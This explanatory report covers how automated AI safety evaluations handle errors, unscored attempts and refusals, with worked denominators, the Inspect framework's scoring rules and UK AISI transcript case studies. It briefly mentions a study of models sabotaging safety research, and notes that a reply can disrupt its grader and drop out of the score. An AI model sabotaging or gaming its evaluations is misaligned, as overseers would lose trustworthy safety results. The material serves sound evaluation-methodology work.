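# Errors, Partial Results and Pass/Fail Reporting in Automated AI Safety Evaluations

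## How an automated evaluation turns attempts into a safety score

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or will do so when asked. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. Much of this testing is automated. A program sends hundreds or thousands of prompts to the model, other code judges the replies, and the reader gets a percentage, such as harmful answers to 5% of the prompts or 30% of the hacking tasks completed.

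Some attempts can't be judged because the connection to the model drops, a tool crashes, time runs out, or the grading software returns something unreadable. To calculate a percentage, someone has to decide whether to count those attempts in the numerator and the denominator. That decision may sit in a default setting or a single line of code, and readers can't see it from the percentage alone, but it can change the evaluation's conclusion.

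CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides safety evaluations into those that examine a model's outputs and those that examine what people do with the model, for instance by comparing testers with and without access to it. Automated tests mostly examine outputs. CSET also warns that all of these tests measure proxies. To assess whether a model would help with a biological attack, for example, evaluators measure something related, such as whether it supplies accurate information about dangerous agents. Whether the proxy tracks the risk is a large question. When attempts are lost, there is also a smaller, more mechanical question of whether the evaluation measured the proxy at all.

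### From prompt to percentage

A *test item* is one question, prompt or task in an evaluation. An *attempt* is one try by the model at one item, and a *run* is one execution of the whole evaluation, usually made up of many attempts. The *harness* is the software that carries out a run. It sends the items to the model, hosts the tools, handles errors, writes the log and calls the code that scores the result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record of an attempt into inputs, an execution loop and outputs, and problems can occur in each.

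Suppose the item tests an agent, a model that can use tools as well as write. The agent has a web search tool and an email account, and the prompt asks it to find a journalist's home address and send her a threat. The safe behaviour is to decline.

The harness first assembles everything the model will see: the prompt, the list of tools, the limits on time and steps, and any standing instructions. The test's authors supply the prompt, the scaffold (the tools, prompts and feedback loops wrapped around the model) adds more text, and the company that serves the model may add its own instructions. Because the text comes from several sources, it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the model saw.

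An item can also be faulty before a model attempts it. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline, and found faults in 25. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the 13-model average on the benchmark's strictest measure, the share of tasks an agent completes on all five attempts, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Nearly all of that rise comes from the smaller denominator, since 20.8% of 50 tasks and 40% of 25 tasks are both about ten tasks.

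Once the inputs are assembled, the harness sends its request to the model, usually through the provider's interface. The model may comply or decline. The provider's filter may block the prompt or the reply, or the interface may return an error because the servers are overloaded. *Refusal* covers both the model's decision to decline and a block by the provider's filter, although a block reflects how the provider's service behaves and doesn't show what the model would have done. Kirgis and colleagues also separate hard refusals, in which the model openly declines, from soft ones, in which it stops engaging without explanation. A soft refusal can be hard to tell from a dropped connection.

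If the model complies with the request, it calls the search tool, and the harness runs the search and returns the result to the model for the next step. This loop continues until the agent decides it has finished or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. A step can fail because of the environment, as when the search service is down or nobody set up the email account, or because the model calls a working tool with malformed arguments. These failures can look much alike in the *transcript*, the full record of the attempt's messages, tool calls and tool outputs, because both can appear as a call followed by an error message. In the published work that Kirgis and colleagues surveyed, tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks in some evaluations, and supplying a missing tool frequently raised performance by more than 10%.

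Attempts that reach a limit are harder to classify. If an evaluation is presented as a measure of what an agent can do in an hour, running out of time is a valid result. If it is presented as a measure of what the model could do for a patient attacker, an attempt stopped by the time limit doesn't show whether the model could have succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about token budgets, which cap the amount of text a model may process. A tight cap makes the score wrong if the benchmark is presented as a measure of general capacity for cyberattacks. If the benchmark is explicitly limited to one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the score is right but may not carry over to other settings.

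Once the loop ends, code called the *scorer* turns the attempt into a value such as correct, incorrect or harmful. Some scorers compare the answer with an expected text or run software tests on it. The threatening email has no expected text, so its scorer would send the transcript to a *grader*, a second language model with written instructions for distinguishing harmful from harmless behaviour. If all goes well, the result is a *verdict*, a judgement about how the evaluated model behaved.

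A crash in the scoring code is an *error*, meaning a failure of the harness, environment, interface or scoring code that stops an attempt or its scoring. If the grader refuses to grade an attempt that contains a threat, or writes a paragraph where the scorer expects a single word, the attempt has finished without a verdict and is an *unscored attempt*.

A scorer can also give the wrong verdict. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, that led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, overly strict confidence intervals around the expected answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Because every attempt still has a verdict in the log, people find such mistakes only by reading the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want logs to include the grader's input, instructions and decision.

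The harness records a verdict for each attempt, or a description of the error if something broke. Harnesses differ in how finely they categorize these outcomes. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, has its own set of types and calls a test item a "sample". The final piece of code then calculates a rate from the log. For adversarial prompts, this is usually the *attack success rate*, the share of prompts that the scorer judged to have drawn a harmful response. On long tasks, an agent may earn *partial credit*, a score for progress on a task it did not complete. *Coverage* is the share of planned attempts that received a verdict.

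### Three ways to count an attempt without a verdict

An evaluator sends 200 harmful prompts to a model. The model gives 10 harmful answers and refuses 150 times. The remaining 40 attempts end without a verdict, so coverage is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The attack success rate depends on how the evaluator treats those 40 attempts.

| Treatment of the 40 attempts | Calculation | Attack success rate |
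|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 10 / 200 | 5% |
| Count them as unsafe | (10 + 40) / 200 | 25% |
| Drop them | 10 / 160 | 6.25% |

Counting the 40 attempts as safe fits a literal reading of the test, which checks for harmful answers and found none among them. A program also does this if it starts every attempt at zero and adds a point only when it detects harm, so an evaluator can adopt this rule without choosing it. Counting them as unsafe suits someone who must decide on a release and prefers a false alarm to a missed danger, but it means a bad network connection can make a model look dangerous.

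Dropping the 40 attempts without verdicts assumes that they resemble the others. At 6.25%, two or three of them would be harmful. That assumption may be reasonable if a server failed at random, but it is much less reasonable if the harm and the missing verdict have a common cause. A long, detailed answer to a dangerous question is more likely to hit a length limit than a one-line refusal, and a grader may be more likely to refuse to judge text that is dangerous. If 20 of the 40 were harmful, the true rate would be 30 out of 200, or 15%.

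In general, with N planned attempts, H harmful answers and M missing verdicts, the three rates are H/N, (H + M)/N and H/(N − M). The lowest and highest differ by M/N, here 20 percentage points, however the model behaved on the other attempts. The third rate, which drops the missing attempts, always lies between the other two or equals one of them. An evaluator who does not want to choose one rate can publish the lowest and highest as a range.

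Comparisons between models are even more sensitive to how missing attempts are counted, because the rule alone can change which model looks safer. For example, a second model might receive a verdict on all 200 prompts and give 12 harmful answers, a rate of 6% under any rule. If missing attempts count as safe, the first model looks safer, with a rate of 5%. If they are dropped, its rate rises to 6.25% and the second model looks safer.

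In an extreme case, the evaluator's access key has expired and all 200 attempts fail to connect. Counting them as safe gives an attack success rate of 0%, even though none of them reached the model. Counting them as unsafe gives 100%. Dropping them leaves zero divided by zero, an undefined rate that at least doesn't misrepresent the model. *Unit Test Results*, an old software test report in the Eclipse project's archive, shows this outcome, with zero tests, zero failures, zero errors, and a success rate of "NaN" ("not a number").

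Some metrics magnify the effect of lost attempts. The τ-Bench measure credits an item only if the agent succeeds on all five attempts. Suppose an agent would succeed every time, but the harness loses 5% of attempts at random and records them as failures. The chance that none of an item's five attempts is lost is 0.95 to the fifth power, so the agent would score about 77% instead of 100%. A jailbreak test that counts a success if any of five attempts works is less affected by the same fault, because another attempt on the same prompt may still succeed.

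### Which way an error pushes the result

Whether misreading an error makes the model look safer depends on what the test measures. CSET describes capability tests, which check for knowledge or skills a model ideally would not have, and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards. Other tests require the model to do something right, such as asking the user to confirm before it spends money.

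| Kind of test | Example | How the error gets misread | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response | Will the model write the threat? | "No harmful answer" | Model looks safer |
| Dangerous capability | Can the model break into the server? | "Task failed" | Model looks safer |
| Required safe behaviour | Does the model ask before it pays? | "Fail" | Model looks less safe |

The dangerous-capability row is the easiest to overlook because its log entry is "failed", which sounds like bad news for the model. Developers have good reason to look for a broken tool when a model scores poorly on an ordinary coding benchmark, but they have less motive when the task is to break into a server, because a low score is then welcome. Refusals cause a related confusion. A refusal is a good result in a harmful-response test, but in a capability test it shows only that the model would not do the task on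 that occasion, not whether it could.

Combining these kinds of test into one published average can hide errors completely. Lost attempts on the harmful prompts raise the average and lost attempts on the required behaviours lower it, so a run with serious faults may still get an ordinary score.

### How software testers separate failures from errors

Programmers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. JUnit, a popular framework for testing Java programs, keeps separate lists of failures and errors. The programmer writes assertions, which are checks that the program does what it should, such as that a function returns 10. JUnit records a failure if an assertion does not hold, and an error if anything else goes wrong and interrupts the test. Its source code describes a failure as "anticipated and checked for with assertions" and errors as "unanticipated problems". JUnit counts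 a run as successful only when both lists are empty.

JUnit sorts problems by how they surface, regardless of who caused them, so a crash in the program under test counts as an error, just as a mistake in the test does. For example, an OCaml library that writes JUnit-style reports defines an errored test as one that had either an unanticipated problem, such as an uncaught exception, or "a problem with the implementation of the test". In an AI evaluation, "error" has a narrower meaning that excludes misbehaviour by the model itself.

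The distinction between errors and failures was also sometimes lost when results passed from one program to another. According to a history in Qt's bug tracker, JUnit originally had no XML reports. They came from Apache Ant, a tool for building Java software, and there was some confusion about the format because it had no official schema. Current versions of JUnit still write a compatible file. Ant has separate settings for stopping a build on errors and on failures, but the Apache Ant *JUnit* manual says next to the failure setting that "errors are considered failures as well". In *results*, a developer named Vadkerti corrected a test pipeline that had listed errors under failures, because this was "causing confusion".

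The opposite mistake, counting an error as a pass, also occurs. *Upload Junit Results*, a post on the user forum of the software company SmartBear, describes importing the results of three tests, of which one had passed, one had failed an assertion, and one had thrown an exception. The file had recorded the error correctly, but the import tool displayed two passes and one failure, as it would under the count-as-safe rule. This is one person's account of one product.

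Telecommunications engineers went further. ETSI, the European standards body for the field, maintains TTCN-3, a language for writing tests of communication systems, and ETSI's *ES 201 873-1* (2021) gives every test case one of five verdicts:

- "none", the starting value, which remains if nothing sets another;
- "pass";
- "inconc", or inconclusive, which ETSI defines elsewhere as the verdict for an observed result that fits neither pass nor fail;
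- "fail";
- "error", which signals that something went wrong in running the test case.

A TTCN-3 test case may have several components running in parallel, each with its own verdict, and the language has rules for merging them. A verdict can only get worse. Any other verdict can replace "none", "inconc" (inconclusive) or "fail" can replace "pass", only "fail" can replace "inconc", and "fail" stays. "Error" is outside this order. Only the test system can set it, not the test's author, and no other verdict overrides it. ETSI's 2024 release notes, *TTCN-3 part 1 (2024) V4.16.1 published*, list no change to these rules.

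For the 200 prompts, the scheme would give 150 passes, 10 failures and 40 attempts marked "none", "inconc" or "error", so the 40 would remain visible. It would not produce an attack success rate, because TTCN-3 assigns a verdict to each test case and has no rule for turning verdicts into a percentage.

The TTCN-3 rule that "error" outranks "fail" would also need changing. If the mail server crashes and stops the test case a second after the agent sends the threatening email, the final verdict is "error". This makes sense for telecommunications equipment, because the engineers repair the test system and run the case again. In a safety evaluation that nobody reruns, the same rule would remove a harmful act from the numerator, although the transcript contains it.

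Even in TTCN-3, people choose how a timeout is recorded, and the same lack of response from the system under test can get three different verdicts, depending on which timer runs out. If the person running a test case sets an overall time limit and the case exceeds it, the verdict is "error". A test author can also write a timer into the test, and in one of the standard's examples, a component that does not finish within ten seconds gets "fail". ETSI's *LibCommon_VerdictControl*, a shared library for test authors, turns a timeout into "inconc".

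## Inspect's rules for wrong answers, crashes and failed grading

TTCN-3 separates errors from failures but does not calculate a percentage. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) framework, has to do both because evaluators use it to produce figures such as accuracy. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* sets out the rules for people who write scorers. A scorer can handle an attempt in three ways, and the choice determines whether the attempt is included in the denominator.

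A scorer can return a verdict, such as correct or incorrect, which counts toward the metrics. It can also raise an error, which is how a Python program usually stops when something breaks. Inspect then saves the error with the attempt, and that scorer produces no score. Finally, the scorer can return an unscored result, which means its code ran to the end without reaching a verdict. Inspect stores this as NaN and leaves it out of the metrics.

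### One run, several possible accuracies

UK AISI illustrates the rules with a run of four test items and one attempt at each.

| Attempt | What happened | Stored value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model answered correctly | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | The model answered incorrectly | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | The scoring code raised an error | No score | No |
| 4 | The scorer could not read the grader's verdict | NaN | No |

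Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, with two scored attempts and one unscored. The error appears in neither count, only in the record of the third attempt, so someone who sees "2 scored, 1 unscored" could think the run had three items. Coverage is two out of four items, so the true accuracy could range from 1/4, if both missing answers were wrong, to 3/4, if both were right.

The result changes if the third attempt crashes while the model is still working on the item and the evaluator has turned on `score_on_error`. Inspect then runs the scorer on whatever the attempt had produced before the crash. If the scorer marks that partial state incorrect, the attempt counts in the denominator and accuracy falls to 1/3. The setting wouldn't change the result in the table, because there the scorer itself failed.

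The figure of 1/2 also depends on the evaluator having set Inspect to continue after errors. By default, Inspect stops a run at the first error, so the evaluator would get the log of an interrupted run instead of an accuracy.

Some evaluations use several scorers on each attempt. If one scorer finishes before another crashes, Inspect keeps the finished score and counts it towards that scorer's metrics, provided the run continues. Percentages from the same run can therefore be based on different numbers of attempts.

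### Whose output the scorer could not read

Inspect treats a missing answer differently from a missing grade. If a prompt tells the model to end its reply with a line such as "ANSWER: B" and the model leaves that line out, Inspect's built-in `pattern()` and `answer()` scorers mark the attempt incorrect. If the model's reply is fine but the grader model doesn't give a grade, the attempt is left unscored. UK AISI treats the grader as part of the measuring instrument, so the grader's failure doesn't count against the model being tested.

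Inspect has two labels for a model that fails. INCORRECT covers answers that are wrong or unusable, including badly formatted ones. NOANSWER covers attempts that produced nothing to grade, such as an empty reply or a refusal that the scorer detected. Both are worth 0 by default and stay in the denominator. A scorer can add a standard code to record the cause.

| Reason code | Whose failure | Meaning | Usual effect |
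|---|---|---|---|
| `invalid_response_format` | Evaluated model | Reply breaks the requested format | Counts as 0 |
| `refusal` | Evaluated model | Scorer detected a refusal | Counts as 0 |
| `no_response` | Evaluated model | Reply is empty | Counts as 0 |
| `grader_failed` | Grader | No usable verdict | Left out |
| `scoring_failed` | Scorer | No result | Left out |

The codes are optional, so an attempt without one may still have gone wrong. Authors can also write their own codes, and the same cause can get different codes from different scorers. When a model returns an empty reply, most text-matching scorers record `no_response` and a zero. The `perplexity()` scorer, which measures how well a model predicts a text, instead records `scoring_failed` and excludes the attempt from the metrics. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), an earlier revision used `no_response` there too, but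 the developers changed it because of this exclusion, even though the empty reply came from the model. Totals of reason codes across different scorers are likely to include a few such inconsistencies.

Inspect also handles two kinds of grader failure differently. If the grader answers but the scorer can't read the grade, Inspect doesn't ask again, and scoring finishes normally with the result unscored. If the request to the grader still fails with an interface error after the usual repeat requests, Inspect treats it as a scoring error. If the evaluator has turned on retries, the whole attempt may then be rerun, including the evaluated model's reply. In a harmful-response test, a model could write the threatening email, go ungraded because of a grader outage, and decline on the second try, so that only the second reply would get a verdict.

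### Four settings for errors and refusals

A scorer classifies each attempt, but the run's settings control how Inspect handles errors. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* covers four relevant settings.

| Setting | Default | Effect when changed or turned on |
|---|---|---|
| `fail_on_error` | True: the first error stops the run | False: errors never fail the run. 0.1: the run fails if more than 10% of attempts have errors. 5: it fails after more than five errors |
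| `retry_on_error` | Off | Reruns a failed attempt, once or up to a chosen number of times, before treating it as an error |
| `score_on_error` | Off | Scores whatever a crashed attempt had produced |
| `fail_on_refusal` | Off | Turns a filter refusal into an error |

The default for `fail_on_error` is strict, and people may relax it because errors are likely in large runs. If each of 1,000 attempts had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error, only about 37% of runs would finish without one. UK AISI suggests that evaluators might tolerate some errors during development but none in production. After an interruption, they can use the `eval-retry` command, which keeps the completed attempts, reruns the failed ones and writes a new log. If they tolerate errors in up to 10% of attempts, a run of 200 can lose 20 and still produce an accuracy from the remaining 180.

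Inspect uses up any retries before applying `score_on_error`, which affects only the last try. The error still counts towards the `fail_on_error` threshold, but the threshold then determines how Inspect labels the finished log and no longer stops the run midway.

UK AISI offers `score_on_error` for evaluations in which a crash is a meaningful outcome, often a failing one, such as when an agent does part of the job and then crashes itself. Scoring a crash makes sense if the agent caused it, but the setting applies to the whole run, and a sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent's commands run) can also crash for unrelated reasons. In a hacking test, a server outage would then add zeros to the model's results.

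Refusals have their own setting because Inspect doesn't treat them as errors. When a provider's filter blocks a response, Inspect records the stop reason `content_filter`, lets the attempt continue, and scores whatever the agent produced. If the provider blocks an agent's first request in a dangerous-capability test, the agent will therefore probably score zero, the same as an agent that tried and failed.

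UK AISI added `fail_on_refusal` in September 2026 to let evaluators separate the two. The setting treats a blocked attempt as an error. Under the default `fail_on_error`, the first refusal would stop the run, so an evaluator who wants to count refusals also has to raise the error tolerance. The setting appears to depend on the stop reason, so a refusal written in ordinary prose would not trigger it, and the scorer would have to recognise the refusal from the text.

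Another option can give the scorer an answer from a model other than the one being evaluated. With newer Claude models on Anthropic's own interface, an evaluator can name fallback models, and Anthropic's server passes the request to one of them if the first model refuses. UK AISI added support for this in June 2026, along with a record of each fallback. Without that record, a reader of the log could credit the evaluated model with another model's reply.

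### When a run counts as a success

Each Inspect log has a status for the whole run. UK AISI's *Log Files* lists three statuses for the log format: "started", "success" and "error". Its section on command-line tools adds a fourth, "cancelled", which is also in the changelog's definition of the status field. "Started" can mean that the run is still going or that the program stopped before it could write anything else. UK AISI advises analysts to check for "success" before using any results.

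The check catches interrupted runs, but "success" doesn't mean that every attempt worked. A run ends as a success if its errors stay within the chosen tolerance. A completed run with `score_on_error` on and `fail_on_error` off also ends as a success, no matter how many attempts crashed.

If the computer runs out of memory or loses power, the log keeps the status "started" and lacks any attempts that Inspect had completed but not yet written to it. Inspect saves these attempts in a separate database for three days, and `inspect log recover` combines the database with the log. By default, recovery gives the log the status "error" and marks attempts that were still in progress as cancelled errors, so that a later retry will run them again.

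That default can produce an endless loop: a few attempts hang, someone kills the process, and the same attempts hang again on retry. Since September 2026, evaluators have been able to tell the recovery command to record the hung attempts as final errors instead. Once every expected attempt has a final record, and if Inspect can recalculate the metrics, the log's status becomes "success" and Inspect no longer retries it automatically. Errors that occurred before the crash also become final. The `--incomplete-max` option lets evaluators cap the number of attempts that recovery may close this way, so that a provider outage isn't recorded as a finished evaluation.

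The same attempts hang each time, so they are unlikely to be a random sample. If they are the long, ambitious attempts in a hacking test, the finished log will lack some of the most important evidence.

Operators can also end a live run early and still get an ordinary completed log. In September 2026, UK AISI added a field that records how many attempts such a log resolved. The same release fixed a bug affecting tasks that an operator had ended early, with the running attempts scored or marked as errors. A later run of the same set of evaluations could treat the log as complete and reuse it, in which case the queued items never ran.

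### How missing attempts drop out of the counts

Apart from errors, the counts of scored and unscored attempts come close to measuring coverage directly when each item has one attempt. When an item has several, Inspect combines them into one value, by default their average, before counting, so the counts are of items rather than attempts.

In a minimal example from UK AISI, one attempt at an item is correct and another is unscored. Inspect averages the scores it has, gets 1, and reports one scored item and none unscored. If this happened on all 100 items of a larger test, the log's summary would show 100 scored, 0 unscored and an accuracy of 100%, although half of the attempts were unscored. The individual records would still contain the 100 unscored results.

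Averaging also erases the NOANSWER label, because Inspect converts it to 0 before it calculates the metrics. An item the model refused twice therefore gets the same value as one it got wrong twice. The combined score may also lose the reason codes if they differ between attempts. To get a refusal rate, an evaluator has to count refusals in the individual attempts or combine the attempts with a method that keeps the labels.

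Since September 2025, Inspect has also let a scorer return `None`, Python's value for "nothing here", to show that it did not score an item. This suits evaluations in which each scorer handles only some of the items. `None` leaves no score entry and adds nothing to the unscored count, so if a scorer returns it when a grader fails, the failed grade is missing from both the scored and unscored counts. With one attempt per item and one scorer, an analyst can find how many grades are missing by subtracting the scored, unscored and errored attempts from the number planned.

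Until May 2026, one of Inspect's metrics for repeated attempts could turn missing verdicts into a perfect score. The metric, `pass_at(k)`, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The usual formula, for n scored attempts of which c succeeded, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Programs often take a shortcut and return 1 whenever there are fewer than k failures, since any k attempts must then include a success. The shortcut is valid only if at least k attempts have scores. Suppose k is 5, three attempts failed and two have no verdict. There are fewer than five failures, so the program returns 1, although no attempt succeeded. UK AISI doesn't spell out the cause, but the changelog records that scores "previously inflated to 1.0" when fewer than k attempts had scores. Inspect now returns an unscored result. In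 a hacking test, the old behaviour would have made a model look more dangerous than the evidence allowed.

Since July 2026, Inspect's `mean()` function has returned 0 for an empty list of scores, as `accuracy()` already did. It previously returned NaN. On a harmful-response test, 0 is the best possible result, so a run with no scores can look like a perfect one. Some metrics still report NaN when every attempt is unscored, according to a September entry, but anyone who sees a zero should check the number of scored attempts beside it.

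### What changed between August 2025 and October 2026

The August 2025 version of UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* described simpler rules. Evaluators could set a tolerance for errors or retry a failed run, and Inspect didn't score attempts that ended in an error. It did score attempts that hit a time, message or token limit, "nearly always as 'incorrect'". The page didn't cover unscored results, scoring crashed attempts or turning refusals into errors.

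Inspect then added support for missing verdicts in stages. In August 2025 it began to leave out NaN values when combining repeated attempts, and in April 2026 scorers got a dedicated way to return an unscored result. The option to score crashed attempts followed in May, but until a fix in July, those scores could appear in the log without counting toward the metrics. A fix in August stopped NaN values from turning into zeros when someone retried a set of evaluations. That bug had turned attempts with no verdict into wrong answers, which the policy was meant to prevent.

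Over the same period UK AISI reclassified several kinds of failure.

| Event | Earlier treatment | New treatment | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer can't read the grader's verdict | Incorrect | Unscored | July 2026 |
| Grader's final letter isn't one of the grades on offer | Scorer used a grade from earlier in the grader's text | Unscored | August 2026 |
| Panel of graders has no majority | Most common grade, with ties settled by grader order | Unscored | September 2026 |
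| Multiple-choice item has no options | Incorrect | Error | September 2026 |
| Maths item has no readable reference answer | Left out silently | Error | September 2026 |
| A cancellation from outside Inspect cuts the attempt short | Scored as completed | Error | September 2026 |
| OpenAI blocks a request over biological risk | Error | Filter refusal, which is scored | October 2026 |

The rule change in the first row is enough to change a safety result. Suppose unreadable grades caused all 40 missing verdicts in the earlier example of 200 harmful prompts. If the scorer uses "correct" to mean that the model gave the harmful answer, the attack success rate is 5% under the old rule and 6.25% under the new one, for the same replies. UK AISI warned in August that rescoring old logs may change both metrics and sample counts, so anyone comparing two Inspect results needs to know the software version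 as well as the settings.

Most of the changes stop a fault in the test from counting as a result for the model, but the change in the last row does the opposite. Before October, a block of this kind failed the attempt and, under the default settings, would have stopped the run. Inspect now scores the attempt unless the evaluator has turned on `fail_on_refusal`. In an evaluation of dangerous biological knowledge, where such blocks are most likely, a run may finish with a lower score without anyone noticing the blocks.

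Since late August 2026, Inspect has logged why a limit stopped an attempt, so analysts can tell whether the model used up its budget or an operator stopped it by hand.

### When a format failure is evidence about the model

There is a good case for Inspect's rule that a badly formatted answer is incorrect. The model didn't follow its instructions, and a program that depended on the reply couldn't have used it. Leaving such answers out would also favour a model that rambles whenever it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and the scorer can't read the other 15 replies. Under Inspect's rule, its accuracy is 60%. If the evaluator dropped the 15 unreadable replies, its accuracy would be 60 out of 85, or about 71%, and some of the gain might come from leaving out questions that the model had no idea how to answer.

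This case depends on the scorer being able to read every reply that follows the instructions, and Inspect's scorers have often failed to do so. UK AISI fixed many such faults in August and September 2026. The multiple-choice code had marked answers incorrect because the model put the letter in bold or in brackets. It had also rejected "ANSWER: A," because of the comma and treated "ANSWER: A, B, and C" as no answer at all. A number-matching scorer had missed "42!". The `pattern()` scorer had marked every answer incorrect if the evaluation author's search pattern lacked the brackets that mark which part to extract. In each case the test was at fault, not the model's reply. The changelog doesn't show how many evaluations were affected.

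The attribution rule identifies the source of the text that the scorer couldn't read, which is not always the cause of the failure. UK AISI partly addresses this problem by telling evaluation authors to use extraction rules that match the format the task requests. If the prompt never states a format, or the scorer is stricter than the prompt, a parsing failure is evidence about the test rather than the model.

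Even with a fair prompt and a sound scorer, whether a formatting error should count as a failure depends on what the evaluation claims to measure. If an agent has to send commands to a payment system, a malformed command is a failure because the payment won't go through. But a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry is supposed to measure what the model knows. Giving a correct answer zero because its letter is in bold makes the model look safer than it is, since a person who wanted that knowledge could still read the answer.

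An analyst can find out why replies were unreadable by filtering the log for `invalid_response_format` and reading them. Some will contain a clear answer in an unexpected style, some will break off at a token limit, and some will give no definite answer. If 12 of the 15 unreadable replies in the example contained the right letter, the model answered 72 of the 100 questions correctly, and a score of 60% would understate its accuracy by 12 percentage points. The evaluator could fix the extraction rule and rescore the stored replies, or correct individual scores by hand. When someone edits a score, Inspect keeps the original value, and the editor can add a name and a reason.

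This kind of filtering only works on recent logs, because the `pattern()` and `answer()` scorers began using the reason code at the end of August 2026, and the maths and multiple-choice scorers in mid-September. Older logs are harder to search, partly because UK AISI changed the label twice. In April 2026 it switched the `pattern()` scorer from INCORRECT to NOANSWER for replies the scorer couldn't match, and in August it switched back and added the reason code. Default scores didn't change, since both labels are worth 0. But an analyst who counted NOANSWER labels across the year would see format failures appear in April and disappear in August because of the label changes, not because of the models.

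The rule for graders needs the same scrutiny, because their failures may not be random. The evaluated model's reply can cause one directly. In April 2026 UK AISI began neutralising structural markers in the text that Inspect passes to graders, presumably because a reply containing such markers could disrupt the grading prompt. If that happened, the model's reply would cause the grader to return an unreadable grade, and Inspect would drop the attempt. The replies behind `grader_failed` therefore need reading too, especially when one model has many more of these failures than another.

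## Refusals in two UK AI Security Institute studies

An attempt can finish without an error and receive a valid grade without showing what the model can do. UK AISI found many such attempts in its hacking tests, where one model repeatedly refused the work and the scorer marked the attempts as failures. UK AISI later tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and some of those models often refused too. The refusals looked similar in the transcripts but affected the two studies' conclusions differently.

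### A refusal typed into the answer tool

UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, published in October 2025, covers nine models from two developers. The models appear only as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, and higher numbers are newer. Each made 10 attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, exercises in which the player breaks into a system or takes a program apart to find a hidden string of text, the flag. That makes 710 attempts per model and 6,390 in all. The headline result was that the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in 10 attempts, two to four times the share for models from early 2024.

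The agents ran in Inspect. Each had a Python tool, a command line, two tools for analysing compiled programs, and a `submit` tool that checked whether a proposed flag was correct. Agents could make any number of guesses. An attempt ended only when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens.

Model B4 used `submit` to refuse, typically entering some variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" instead of a flag. Because the text didn't match the flag, the tool treated it as a wrong guess, and B4 kept refusing until it reached a limit. The attempt then counted as a task not solved. Over its 710 attempts, B4 called `submit` about 60,000 times, an average of 85 calls per attempt.

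Some of the obvious checks for a broken run would have missed B4's refusals. The harness prompted the model to continue whenever a reply contained no tool call, so a large number of these prompts in a transcript suggests that the agent has stopped working. B4's refusals were tool calls, so they didn't trigger the prompt. B4 called a tool in nearly every message, which none of the other B models did. UK AISI also checked for tool calls that the harness couldn't parse and found a negligible number. Inspect's later setting for turning filter blocks into errors probably wouldn't have helped either, because B4 wrote its refusals itself.

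### How transcript length exposed the refusals

The researchers first read a selection of failed transcripts from ten tasks and noticed B4 refusing, but they couldn't tell from such a small sample how common this was. They then plotted the number of messages in every transcript. Most had between 100 and 800, and those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes, since solving a task ends the attempt. About 30% of B4's transcripts had roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were refusals.

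Thirty percent of 710 is about 213 attempts, which roughly fits the count of tool calls. If each refusal took up three messages (the refusal, the tool's output and a prompt about the incorrect submission), 213 transcripts of 800 messages would contain about 54,000 refusals, or most of the 60,000 calls.

Counting messages costs almost nothing. The researchers also used a language model, GPT-4.1, to search for particular statements one message at a time. Searching 90 transcripts of failed attempts cost about £30 per statement, and they didn't search the full set this way.

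UK AISI called the refusals "a serious fault in our results". The researchers wrote that if B4 hadn't attempted a third of the tasks, "we couldn't comment on whether it could solve them". But B4 refused 30% of attempts, which doesn't necessarily mean it left a third of the tasks unattempted, and the difference affects the headline figure. If B4 refused about three of the ten attempts at every task, each task still had seven real attempts. For a task that B4 can solve one time in ten, the chance of at least one success would then fall from 65% to 52%. If B4 instead refused all ten attempts at 21 tasks and hardly any elsewhere, it couldn't have scored above 50 out of 71, or 70%, however good it was at hacking.

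There is some evidence of clustering. The researchers charted one attempt by each model at each of ten tasks that no model had solved. B4 hardly used the command line or Python on seven of the ten. But these were among the hardest tasks in the suite, so B4 may have behaved differently on the rest.

A keyword search also found refusals by B5. The sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" appeared at least once in 10% of its transcripts, compared with 30% for B4. A usage-policy warning from the developer appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. These groups may overlap, so between 31% and 41% of B5's transcripts contained the refusal, the warning or both. This is weaker evidence of lost attempts than there is for B4, because a warning may appear once in a transcript where the agent otherwise works normally. B5 was one of the two models that solved 55% of the tasks. Its score may therefore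 be too low, but the search isn't enough to determine by how much.

The GPT-4.1 scan found almost no refusals by B5. It used only a few transcripts per model and measured the share of messages that contained a refusal, so one warning in 500 messages would count as 0.2%. It also covered only the models' written commentary, and more than three-quarters of B5's messages had none.

*Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, UK AISI's shorter account for general readers, omits B4's result. It describes one agent that refused in 10% of attempts and "another" that triggered the provider's policy detector in 30%. In the full case study, both figures belong to B5, and B4 is the model that refused in 30% of its attempts.

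### Hard refusals and giving up

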